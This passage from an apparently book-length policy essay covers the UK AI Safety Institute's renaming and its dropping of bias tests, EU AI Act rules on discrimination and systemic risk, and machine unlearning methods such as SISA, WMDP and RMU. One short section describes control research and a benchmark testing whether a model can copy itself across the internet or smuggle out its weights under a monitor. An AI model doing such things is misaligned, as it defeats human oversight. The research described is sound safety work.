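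The founding paper also defines the two terms that ministers later swapped. It defines "AI safety" as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether to one person or the whole world, which is close to the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini later proposed. It defines "AI security" as protecting AI systems from malicious attackers. The institute's scope in 2023 included security, but "safety" was the term for nearly all of its work.

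The summit itself had been narrower. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the organisers concentrated on misuse and loss of control.

### Tests for bias, and their disappearance

By February 2024 the institute had two dozen researchers and had organised its tests into misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. The AI Safety Institute (2024) published some early results that month, including two about bias.

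Researchers repeated a 2023 study of image generators with newer models, using the same prompts and looking at the first 12 pictures from each model. The pictures were better than in the original study, but the stereotypes were still there. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still mostly drew people who weren't white.

For the other test, which was new, researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. A language model played the teenager's friend and recommended a career. In the published example, the teenager liked French and history. When the parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When they were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time.

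This is a better test than the multiple-choice questions Anthropic still uses, because it measures advice that could change what somebody earns. But it is only one example, and the institute didn't name the model, so nobody can tell how typical the result was.

The same document has results on hacking, biology and deception. The accuracy of language models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. For a short time, the institute closely resembled the compromise Bristow and colleagues had suggested, a single institution with separate teams for different concerns.

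The institute was already leaving bias out of some model tests months before it was renamed. Its May 2024 results for five language models covered chemistry and biology, hacking, agents and safeguards. Its tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards.

### The renaming

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. According to the announcement, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said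 in the same document that the institute's work "won't change".

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. His department would deal with bias through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems. Near the end, he added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The February announcement had not mentioned risks from the models themselves. In a written statement the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described the institute's subjects as the priorities its staff "have always focussed on".

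The timing and content of Kyle's announcement suggest, but do not prove, that he was trying to please the Trump administration. Three days earlier, US Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that governments were too risk-averse about AI, and Fortune thought Kyle's message was very similar. The announcement also mentioned free speech. Nobody had asked the institute to police speech in 2023, but many American conservatives regarded work on misinformation as censorship.

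Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned" about the loss of attention to bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The founding paper had named the Ada Lovelace Institute among the organisations whose work the government's tests would build on. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "disappointing" in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objects separately to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. The institute worries that governments are bringing frontier models into defence when the models are easy to attack.

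Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, who had led it since it was a taskforce, replied that its focus "from the start has been on security". The summit's priorities and the model tests published in 2024 support him. But his claim depends on a new meaning of "security" that also covers national security and crime. Under the 2023 definition, testing whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent isn't AI security, because nobody is attacking the model.

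Hogarth was roughly right about where the institute's effort went, but Kyle's version is harder to defend. He wrote that the new name reflected the institute's "essential remit", yet the founding paper had included biased outputs and discrimination in that remit, and the institute had published tests of both. Kyle changed what the institute was supposed to do and presented the change as a description of what it had always done.

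### What changed in practice

A few months after the name change, the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which has six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The trade association techUK (2025) summarised the agenda for its members in May.

| Risk | Founding paper, 2023 | Workstreams, February 2024 | Risk areas, 2025 |
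|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, under autonomous systems | Yes, under autonomous systems |
| Manipulation of people | Yes | Yes | Yes, under human influence |
| Fraud and other ordinary crime | Cybercrime only | Cyberattacks only | Yes, with its own team |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Yes, with two published tests | Not listed |
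| Privacy | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

Most rows of the table hardly change. The institute gained a team on crime, whose tests are fairly simple. Researchers write requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reword them many times and send them to various models. Another model then grades each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. As the institute acknowledges, this measures only whether a model complies with a single written request, not whether the answer would be useful to a criminal.

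The social scientists also stayed. An AI Security Institute job advertisement describes a Societal Impacts team that studies crime, trust in information, psychological wellbeing and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or secrets). Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist who was to lead the societal work in 2024, became the institute's research director. The institute therefore gave misinformation more attention than Full Fact might have feared, but it dropped the topic of bias.

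The institute grew throughout, from two dozen researchers to more than 100 technical staff. The government had put £100 million into the original taskforce, and in 2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year. Ministers added £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). By then the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT.

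So a shortage of money doesn't explain why the institute dropped its work on bias. The career-advice test needed a few researchers and access to a model, and an organisation of this size could have run it on every new release. This casts some doubt on Häggström's hope that the two sides needn't compete once resources grow. The institute's resources grew and it still dropped bias, though bias had received only a small share of them.

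One decent argument for the narrower remit is that a public body should probably do what nobody else can. Universities can test a chatbot for bias, but tests for weapons knowledge need secret information and, according to the founding paper, only governments can run them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, similarly warn the institute against overstretching its technical staff. But universities usually get a model after release, when millions of people may already be taking its advice. The institute could have reported a bias before release, while the developer still had time to fix it.

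### Who looks after bias now

The Fairness Innovation Challenge was small and already well under way when Kyle cited it. It opened in October 2023 with up to £400,000 in funding, and in May 2024 the government chose four projects, on healthcare, higher education, finance and recruitment. The projects aimed to reduce bias in particular uses of AI, and none was responsible for checking each new frontier model.

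The government has continued its work on AI assurance. In 2025 it published a plan to make assurance a recognised profession and announced an £11 million fund for new assurance technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report the government's estimate that the British industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Assurance firms can sell bias audits, so the plan may well lead to more of them. But clients have to want these audits, and the interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggested that companies tend to test for whatever affects their business. Neither the plan nor the fund is a substitute for a state tester that has early access to models.

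British discrimination law still applies to an employer who uses a biased system, but the UK has lost a public body that might have found the bias before the employer bought the system.

### The American institute

The United States announced an AI Safety Institute in the same week as Britain, inside the standards agency NIST. Its early tasks included developing standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and it was also meant to help researchers study emerging risks and known impacts. The two institutes were partners from the start and ran the Claude 3.5 Sonnet tests together.

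The Trump administration went further than Kyle. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from the US AI Safety Institute's outside partners, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

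CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for what Lutnick's department called "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It helps write voluntary standards, and in January 2026 it asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. It also assesses foreign models and represents American interests against foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome.

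Loss of control isn't among those examples, although Kyle included it in his letter. The US government still tests AI models for bias, but of a different kind. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did. Those tests don't show whether a hiring program treats Black applicants fairly. Developers' own reports have also shifted towards political bias.

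### The International AI Safety Report

The main international survey of the evidence, the International AI Safety Report, also narrowed in scope. Governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to commission this scientific report on advanced AI, with Yoshua Bengio in charge and the British institute providing the secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Both editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, a term they use for broad effects on society and the economy.

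| Type of risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems | Unreliable systems |
| | Bias | |
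| | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market | Labour market |
| | Global divide in AI research and development | |
| | Market concentration and single points of failure | |
| | Environment | |
| | Privacy | |
| | Copyright | |
| | | Human autonomy |

Six of the 13 subjects no longer have their own sections, and one new subject was added. Bengio's team limited the second edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left broader social impacts to other efforts. The scientific panel on AI that the United Nations agreed in August 2025 to set up is one body that could cover them.

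Catastrophic risks did not simply push out social ones, since jobs stayed on the list and a new entry on autonomy covers matters such as people relying on AI for decisions and companionship. American politics does not explain the whole list either, because copyright was dropped without pressure from a culture war. A shorter report can also treat each subject in more depth.

Still, a minister who reads only the 2026 edition could easily conclude that bias is an old problem that others are already handling. In Britain, a £400,000 grant scheme and a market for auditors were supposed to address it.

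### Security as a name for existential-risk work

Describing AI risk as a security problem has helped people who worry about extinction work with agencies that have secret information and steady budgets. It also makes the risk easier to discuss for civil servants who would be embarrassed to talk about the end of the world. The institute's interim director, as of mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The security services have taken up some of the same worries. In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords quoted the head of MI5 on autonomous systems that may "evade human oversight and control", in an exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*.

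Research on loss of control also seems to have fared well since the name change. Of the seven research areas on the institute's website in 2026, three (alignment, control and autonomy) are mostly about it. The institute has built a benchmark of 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. One task tests whether it can smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, while doing a legitimate job monitored by another model.

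Control research fits the security label quite well, because researchers treat the model as the attacker and ask whether their restrictions would hold. Alignment fits less well, because it tries to produce a model that is not disposed to attack anyone. A model could also do enormous damage by pursuing a badly chosen goal, even with no attacker involved. The institute's own researchers look for such dangers with fault tree analysis, a traditional safety engineering method from the nuclear and aviation industries. They start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it.

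The word "security" also changes who takes an interest in the institute's work. Security agencies keep secrets, although the institute already kept its test methods confidential in 2024 so that developers couldn't prepare for them. More seriously, states compete over security. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. The US had briefly treated an ally's institute as a foreign agency, which is a bad sign for a risk that governments would have to manage together.

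Harms that build up slowly fit the "security" label worst. If Kasirzadeh is right that many smaller harms could leave a society unable to survive a shock, then discrimination and lost privacy belong in existential-risk research, but a security body has no obvious reason to study either. The institute's societal resilience team does study some harms of this kind.

By late 2026 the government was talking openly about loss of control. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed him on the growing risks. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". Burnham responded by proposing an international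 agreement, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes as a compact on "AI safety", using the word that had been dropped from the institute's name.

Under both names, the institute lacked the power to make a company hand over a model. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed this lack of power among ten gaps in British law, along with the lack of any power to halt a release. The MPs also wanted a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies for the public, but separate from the rules on frontier models.

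## The EU's separate rules for discrimination and for catastrophic risk

The European Union has the legal power over frontier developers that the British institute lacks. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, largely separates the rules protecting people's rights from those on the most capable models, much as the British MPs later recommended.

### How the Act divides the work

When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it sorted AI systems by risk, based mostly on their use. It wanted to ban a few uses, regulate "high-risk" ones closely and leave most others alone. Legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act*, a research note by European Parliament staff. These models were hard to fit into the original scheme because a single model can write poems, rank job applicants and explain chemistry.

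High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. A company that sells a system for one of these uses must, among other things, look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The size of the model doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, so even a simple program that ranks job applicants qualifies.

The rules for general-purpose models depend on capability instead. Every developer has to document its model and have a copyright policy. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, with a significant effect on the EU market. That effect can come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact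 capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate the number with a rule of thumb:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is just above the threshold. Training it on half as much text would put it below the threshold. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

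Data-protection law applies alongside both sets of rules.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a small software company rents access to a frontier model from the model's developer, uses it to build a tool that ranks CVs, and sells the tool to a supermarket chain. The Act doesn't say which profession should do each job, so this table lists the specialists a company would normally choose.

| Who | Main duties | Specialists | Regulator |
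|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Assess and reduce systemic risk, secure the model, report serious incidents, document the model for companies that build on it | Catastrophic-risk researchers, security staff, policy staff | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Tool's maker | Manage risks to rights, check data for bias, keep technical records, design for human oversight, make the tool accurate and secure | Fairness researchers, engineers, security and compliance staff | A national market surveillance authority |
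| Supermarket | Follow the instructions, appoint trained people to oversee the tool, keep its logs, tell staff representatives and applicants about it | Recruiters, compliance staff | The same national authority |
| All three, when they handle personal data | Have a legal basis, limit the data, respect people's rights over it | Privacy officers, lawyers | National data-protection authorities |

Suppose the tool marks down people who took parental leave. The model's developer has probably tested whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent, but that testing would not reveal this problem. The tool's maker is supposed to find it. A fairness specialist could write pairs of CVs that differ only in a year's parental leave and compare the scores, which is similar to how researchers have measured bias in CV screening. If the scores differ, the maker can remove dates from the CVs or switch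 to another model, but it usually can't retrain the developer's. Once satisfied, the maker declares that the tool meets the requirements, and the Act doesn't require an outside body to inspect a hiring tool before sale.

The person overseeing the tool at the supermarket must have the authority to overrule its ranking. But the supermarket normally wouldn't have to write the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act requires of public bodies and a few kinds of private company, such as banks that score borrowers. A public hospital that bought the same tool would have to write one.

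The GDPR fills part of this gap. The supermarket's privacy officer would almost certainly need to write a data-protection impact assessment, and applicants have a right, with exceptions, not to face a purely automated decision that seriously affects them. In a 2023 case about credit scoring, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can count as such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. The rule may therefore still apply when a recruiter approves every ranking without reading the CVs. People can also ask a company to erase their data, though erasing it is much harder once a model has been trained on it.

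The AI Office can ask the model's developer for documents on behalf of a national authority examining the hiring tool. This is the main legal link between the people checking for discrimination and the people checking for catastrophic risk. If the developer had also made the hiring tool, the AI Office would have powers over both the model and the tool.

### Discrimination in the drafts of the Code

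The Act contains little detail on how a developer should assess systemic risk. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice with these details, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Anka Reuel, who led the study of 186 release reports, was vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance. Hundreds of people from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on the drafts.

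| Version | Risks that every signatory must assess | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; AI research by AI; manipulation; discrimination | On the list |
| Second draft | The same, with AI research moved under loss of human oversight | On the list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | On a separate list "for potential consideration" |
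| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example to use when looking for other risks |

In the first two drafts, discrimination had to be "large-scale" and "illegal" to count. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, argued that "large-scale" could lead developers to neglect small minorities, whom discrimination law exists to protect. It also argued that "illegal" was a poor test because nobody yet knew exactly how discrimination law applied to these models.

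The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept both words but gave a useful example of the danger: a model that passes on illegal discrimination to many products built on it, such as the CV tool. If 500 companies build hiring tools on the same biased model, its developer could test the model and warn all of them at once. This draft already put privacy on a weaker list, so signatories only had to consider it when they looked for additional risks. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* also pointed out this difference.

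The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to the weaker list too. A developer would have to assess it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The drafters said some of the risks they had removed were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act or other laws dealt with them better, naming the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (which covers online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (which covers the largest technology companies).

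The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is slightly stronger. As well as assessing the four fixed risks, a signatory has to look for others in three steps:

1. It lists risks that its model might pose, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentration of power.
2. It examines their nature and sources. To qualify, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.
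3. It decides which of them are systemic risks from this model.

If discrimination qualifies as an additional risk, the developer must test for it, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable before releasing the model. If it doesn't qualify, the developer has no further duties on it under this chapter. The developer must define measurable levels of danger for each of the four fixed risks, but may use other criteria for additional risks if levels don't suit them. The final text also expanded the list of possible sources of risk to include capabilities that could seriously and persistently violate fundamental rights.

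This selection also affects outside researchers. Signatories promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against those who follow certain rules. But these promises apply only to the systemic risks the developer has identified, so a fairness researcher studying hiring bias can't rely on them unless the developer has already counted discrimination as one.

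### The dispute over the list

The drafters' best argument for separate rules is that the law defines a systemic risk as one "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models, while much weaker software can discriminate, as COMPAS and the face-analysis programs did years before ChatGPT. A developer also doesn't know how a customer's CV tool will use the model, so some bias can only be found in the finished product.

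CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replies that the same definition mentions fundamental rights, and that an explanatory passage in the Act lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. Such passages help judges interpret a law but can't override its definitions. CDT also cites research finding that larger models understood African-American English better but could be more biased against its speakers. This is a good counterexample to the idea that bias is unrelated to advanced capabilities, although it concerns one dialect and an earlier generation of models.

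"Specific to" is also an awkward test for manipulation, which stayed on the list, because people spread effective propaganda without AI. The drafters could answer that a frontier model, unlike a leaflet, can hold personalised conversations with millions of voters. But a frontier model can also read millions of CVs in a way that older software couldn't, so the wording alone doesn't clearly separate manipulation from discrimination.

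CDT's more practical objection is that the other laws leave gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which would exclude the supermarket and the maker of the CV tool. The Digital Markets Act does not require assessments of risks to fundamental rights. The GDPR can apply to a model, but data-protection authorities have said they must decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

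The high-risk rules cover the CV tool, but CDT says they don't reach bias from the underlying model. The tool's maker has to deal only with risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving users technical information. CDT's claim is a bit too strong, since the maker can hide information from the model or choose a different one. But the maker needs to know there is a problem to do either sensibly. Under the third draft, developers had to record how they looked for bias in their data but didn't have to share this with the companies that built on their models.

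CDT also described the draft as out of step with the rest of the world, because the 2025 International AI Safety Report counted privacy and the environment as systemic risks. But that report doesn't use "systemic risk" in the EU's legal sense, and the 2026 edition dropped the sections on both topics, which further weakens the comparison.

Staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, also made the distraction argument in their comments on the Code's first draft. *EU AI Act* warned that extensive work on the risk categories the draft favoured would leave too few resources for risks with better evidence. The Code does determine how a compliance team must spend some of its time, but a developer that has to test for weapons knowledge may hire new people to do it instead of moving staff from other work.

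Signing the Code is voluntary, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) says companies that don't follow it may face closer scrutiny and must show compliance another way. The Dutch responsible AI organisation ALLAI (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign. Musk's xAI, whose release reports had scored zero on every kind of social impact, signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

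### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The high-risk rules were supposed to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. Nine days before then, the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act and postpones them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and countries had been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for checking systems.

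The European standards bodies missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on how a company should manage quality. A small company could try to comply without the rest, but it would have to work out for itself what counts as an adequate check for bias.

These are the main dates as of December 2026:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
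| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, including systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
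| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, postponed by 16 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, postponed by a year |

The Omnibus also made it easier to look for bias. Checking whether a tool rejects disabled applicants more often requires knowing which applicants are disabled, but the GDPR generally forbids the use of health data and other sensitive information without a special legal reason. The original Act gave makers of high-risk systems such a reason. The Omnibus extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to makers and users of other AI systems and models. They can use sensitive data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards, such as deleting it afterwards. This is a sensible compromise between fairness and privacy. The supermarket therefore already has a legal basis for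 checking the tool, well before its duties under the high-risk rules begin.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The Commission had proposed that the office oversee many systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large platforms. This could bring more enforcement of the discrimination and catastrophic-risk rules under one regulator, though national authorities would still normally oversee a CV-screening tool from an independent company.

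Some critics of the Omnibus wanted the rules sooner, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and describes the changes as more cosmetic than real. On this view, the EU has only postponed the problem, and companies will face the same excessive demands in 2027.

### Which half comes first

The rules on catastrophic risk began to apply 28 months before the rules on hiring, and the AI Office can already enforce them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes the office's powers, which include demanding information, evaluating models, ordering a recall and imposing fines. But the first part of the Act to apply was a set of bans, most of which protect rights. The legislators who postponed the duty to check hiring tools also banned "nudification" apps, so they had not lost interest in present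 harms. They acted faster on bans than on procedures that thousands of companies would need to follow.

Much of the gap probably comes from the number of companies involved. The Code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules, and one office in Brussels supervises them. Hiring tools come from a great many companies, many of them small, and authorities in 27 countries will check them. There are no official standards for general-purpose models either, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any, relying on the Code instead. A voluntary code could also have stood in for the missing standards on hiring tools, but getting thousands of companies to agree on one would have been much harder.

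The systemic-risk rules are not clearly stricter than the discrimination rules. The maximum fine is generally the same for both, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Frontier developers choose their own levels of acceptable risk, whereas the Act gives makers of hiring tools a fairly detailed list of requirements. The Code is stricter in one respect, because it usually calls for independent testing before release, while makers of hiring tools can approve their own products.

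The AI Office also needs people who can judge a frontier developer's evidence. When the final Code was published, the office had been promised legal powers but had too few experts to use them. In an accompanying statement, the Code's drafters said the office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff and pointed to the British institute as an example of how to recruit.

Discrimination in hiring was already illegal throughout the EU, and the GDPR applied to applicants' data. Someone the CV tool unfairly rejects can therefore sue now, so the delay is less serious than it looks. But applicants see only their own rejections and would struggle to notice a pattern across thousands of people. The high-risk rules were meant to make the companies look for that pattern before anyone was harmed.

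The two sets of rules also treat older products differently. A developer that released a general-purpose model before August 2025 must make it comply by August 2027. The high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system that is already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly or a public authority uses it. The postponement gives companies another 16 months to sell such systems, so the supermarket could buy its CV tool in November 2027 and use it for years without either company having to follow the high-risk rules.

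## Removing data or knowledge from a trained model

Suppose the maker of the CV-screening tool trained it on a million old job applications, and one of the applicants now wants the company to delete hers. Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure or "right to be forgotten", often entitles her to this. The survey *SoK* (2025) gives three grounds: the company no longer needs the data, it processed them unlawfully, or she has withdrawn her consent. A data-protection authority can also order deletion on its own initiative if the processing was unlawful (Velli, 2024).

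The company can easily delete her file, but whether it must also change the model is less clear. The EDPB (2024), the board of the EU's data-protection authorities, says that a model trained on personal data can't always count as anonymous. According to Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, authorities should consider how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model.

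The most drastic remedy would be to destroy the model. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) say that requiring this when only one person has objected is probably too broad a reading of Article 17, because the model also learned from thousands of other people. Privacy researchers have looked for less drastic methods, which they call "machine unlearning". People worried about biological weapons later adopted the idea.

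### Erasing one person's record

During training, a model sees a few examples at a time, and each batch slightly changes its parameters. Every change depends on all the changes before it, so the applicant's CV also affected what the model learned from each CV that came after hers. Nobody knows how to work out her CV's total effect on the parameters and subtract it. The examples are also usually in random order, so two models trained on the same data will have different parameters, and comparing parameters won't show whether her CV was used.

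Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set a strict standard that allows for this randomness. Training on all million records and then unlearning hers, repeated many times, produces a distribution of possible models. So does repeatedly training on only the other 999,999 records. Unlearning succeeds if the two distributions are identical. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence a result, would meet this standard only with $\varepsilon = 0$, but then no record could influence the model and it would learn nothing.

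Training a new model from scratch without her record meets the standard, but it takes a lot of computation. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation by preparing for deletions in advance. They split the data into separate parts, called shards, and train a small model on each. The small models vote on every answer. When someone asks for deletion, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained that person's record.

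With $N$ records, $S$ shards and $K$ deletion requests handled together, the expected number of records to retrain on is

$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right) - K$$

The term $(1 - 1/S)^K$ is the probability that all $K$ requests miss a given shard. For a million records in 20 shards, the formula gives:

| Requests handled together | Records to retrain on, single model | Records to retrain on, 20 shards | Computation saved |
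|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,999 | 49,999 | 95% |
| 10 | 999,990 | About 401,000 | 60% |
| 60 | 999,940 | About 954,000 | 5% |

Retraining only the affected shards saves almost nothing once there are about three deletion requests per shard, because by then almost every shard has lost at least one record. But Bourtoule and colleagues cite research suggesting that people ask to delete only about one record in a million.

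The company can reduce retraining a bit more by dividing each shard into slices. It adds the slices to the training one at a time, saving a copy of the model after each stage. To delete a record, it goes back to the last copy saved before that record's slice was added and retrains from there. With 50 slices, a single request takes on average 67% of the work of retraining the shard, equivalent to retraining on about 33,700 records. The saving is limited because each stage also repeats the earlier slices, so the last stages take the most work.

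In experiments with 20 shards of 50 slices each, the method made retraining 4.6 times faster for a model of shopping habits and 2.5 times faster for one that read house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. It worked much worse on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Retraining was only 1.4 times faster, and the correct category was among the model's top five guesses 19 percentage points less often. Accuracy fell this much because each small model was trained on too few pictures of each category. In a similar test, starting from a model already trained on public data made this loss much smaller.

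The method could also make a model less fair, which a privacy engineer who looked only at retraining costs would miss. A company could save money by putting the data of the people most likely to request deletion in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that these people may belong to groups that models already treat badly, and that grouping their data could harm fairness.

Researchers are still developing the method for small image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026). It doesn't suit large language models, because retraining even part of a very large model is expensive. The developer also has to divide the data before training, so nobody can apply the method to a model already trained without this step, such as Meta's Llama 3.

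### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead of retraining it. The result should be hard to distinguish from a model that never saw the data. Chuan Guo and colleagues made this precise with a definition modelled on differential privacy. For any set $T$ of possible models,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(\text{the unlearned model is in } T)}{P(\text{the retrained model is in } T)} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

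If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the two probabilities are always equal, which is Bourtoule and colleagues' exact standard. If it is 0.1, they can differ by about 10%.

Proofs of this kind exist mainly for simple models. For others, researchers can test unlearning by having an attacker try to guess whether the applicant's CV was in the training data. If unlearning worked, the attacker should do no better than with a model that was never trained on the CV.

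Training a second large language model just for comparison is too expensive. One workaround is to briefly train a model on biographies of invented people, use an unlearning method to remove some of them, and compare the result with a model that was never trained on the removed ones. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) names TOFU, a benchmark of this type, as a standard test of forgetting, and WMDP as the standard test for hazardous knowledge.

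### WMDP and dangerous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*) came from a large group led by the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement the year before. The group wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so that a user who tricked the model into cooperating would still get nothing useful. They acknowledged that privacy law had made unlearning popular. Most earlier methods erased particular records or facts, but the group wanted to erase whole subjects.

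Experts spent more than $200,000 writing the multiple-choice questions. A public test of real weapons knowledge would have been dangerous, so they asked about related knowledge, such as earlier steps or separate components, and removed anything sensitive. The first version had 4,157 questions. The current one has about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help. Making a weapon takes more than answering questions, so a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

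Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU tries to scramble the activations for dangerous text and leave the others alone. It does this by training the model to minimise a loss with two parts. The first is the forget loss:

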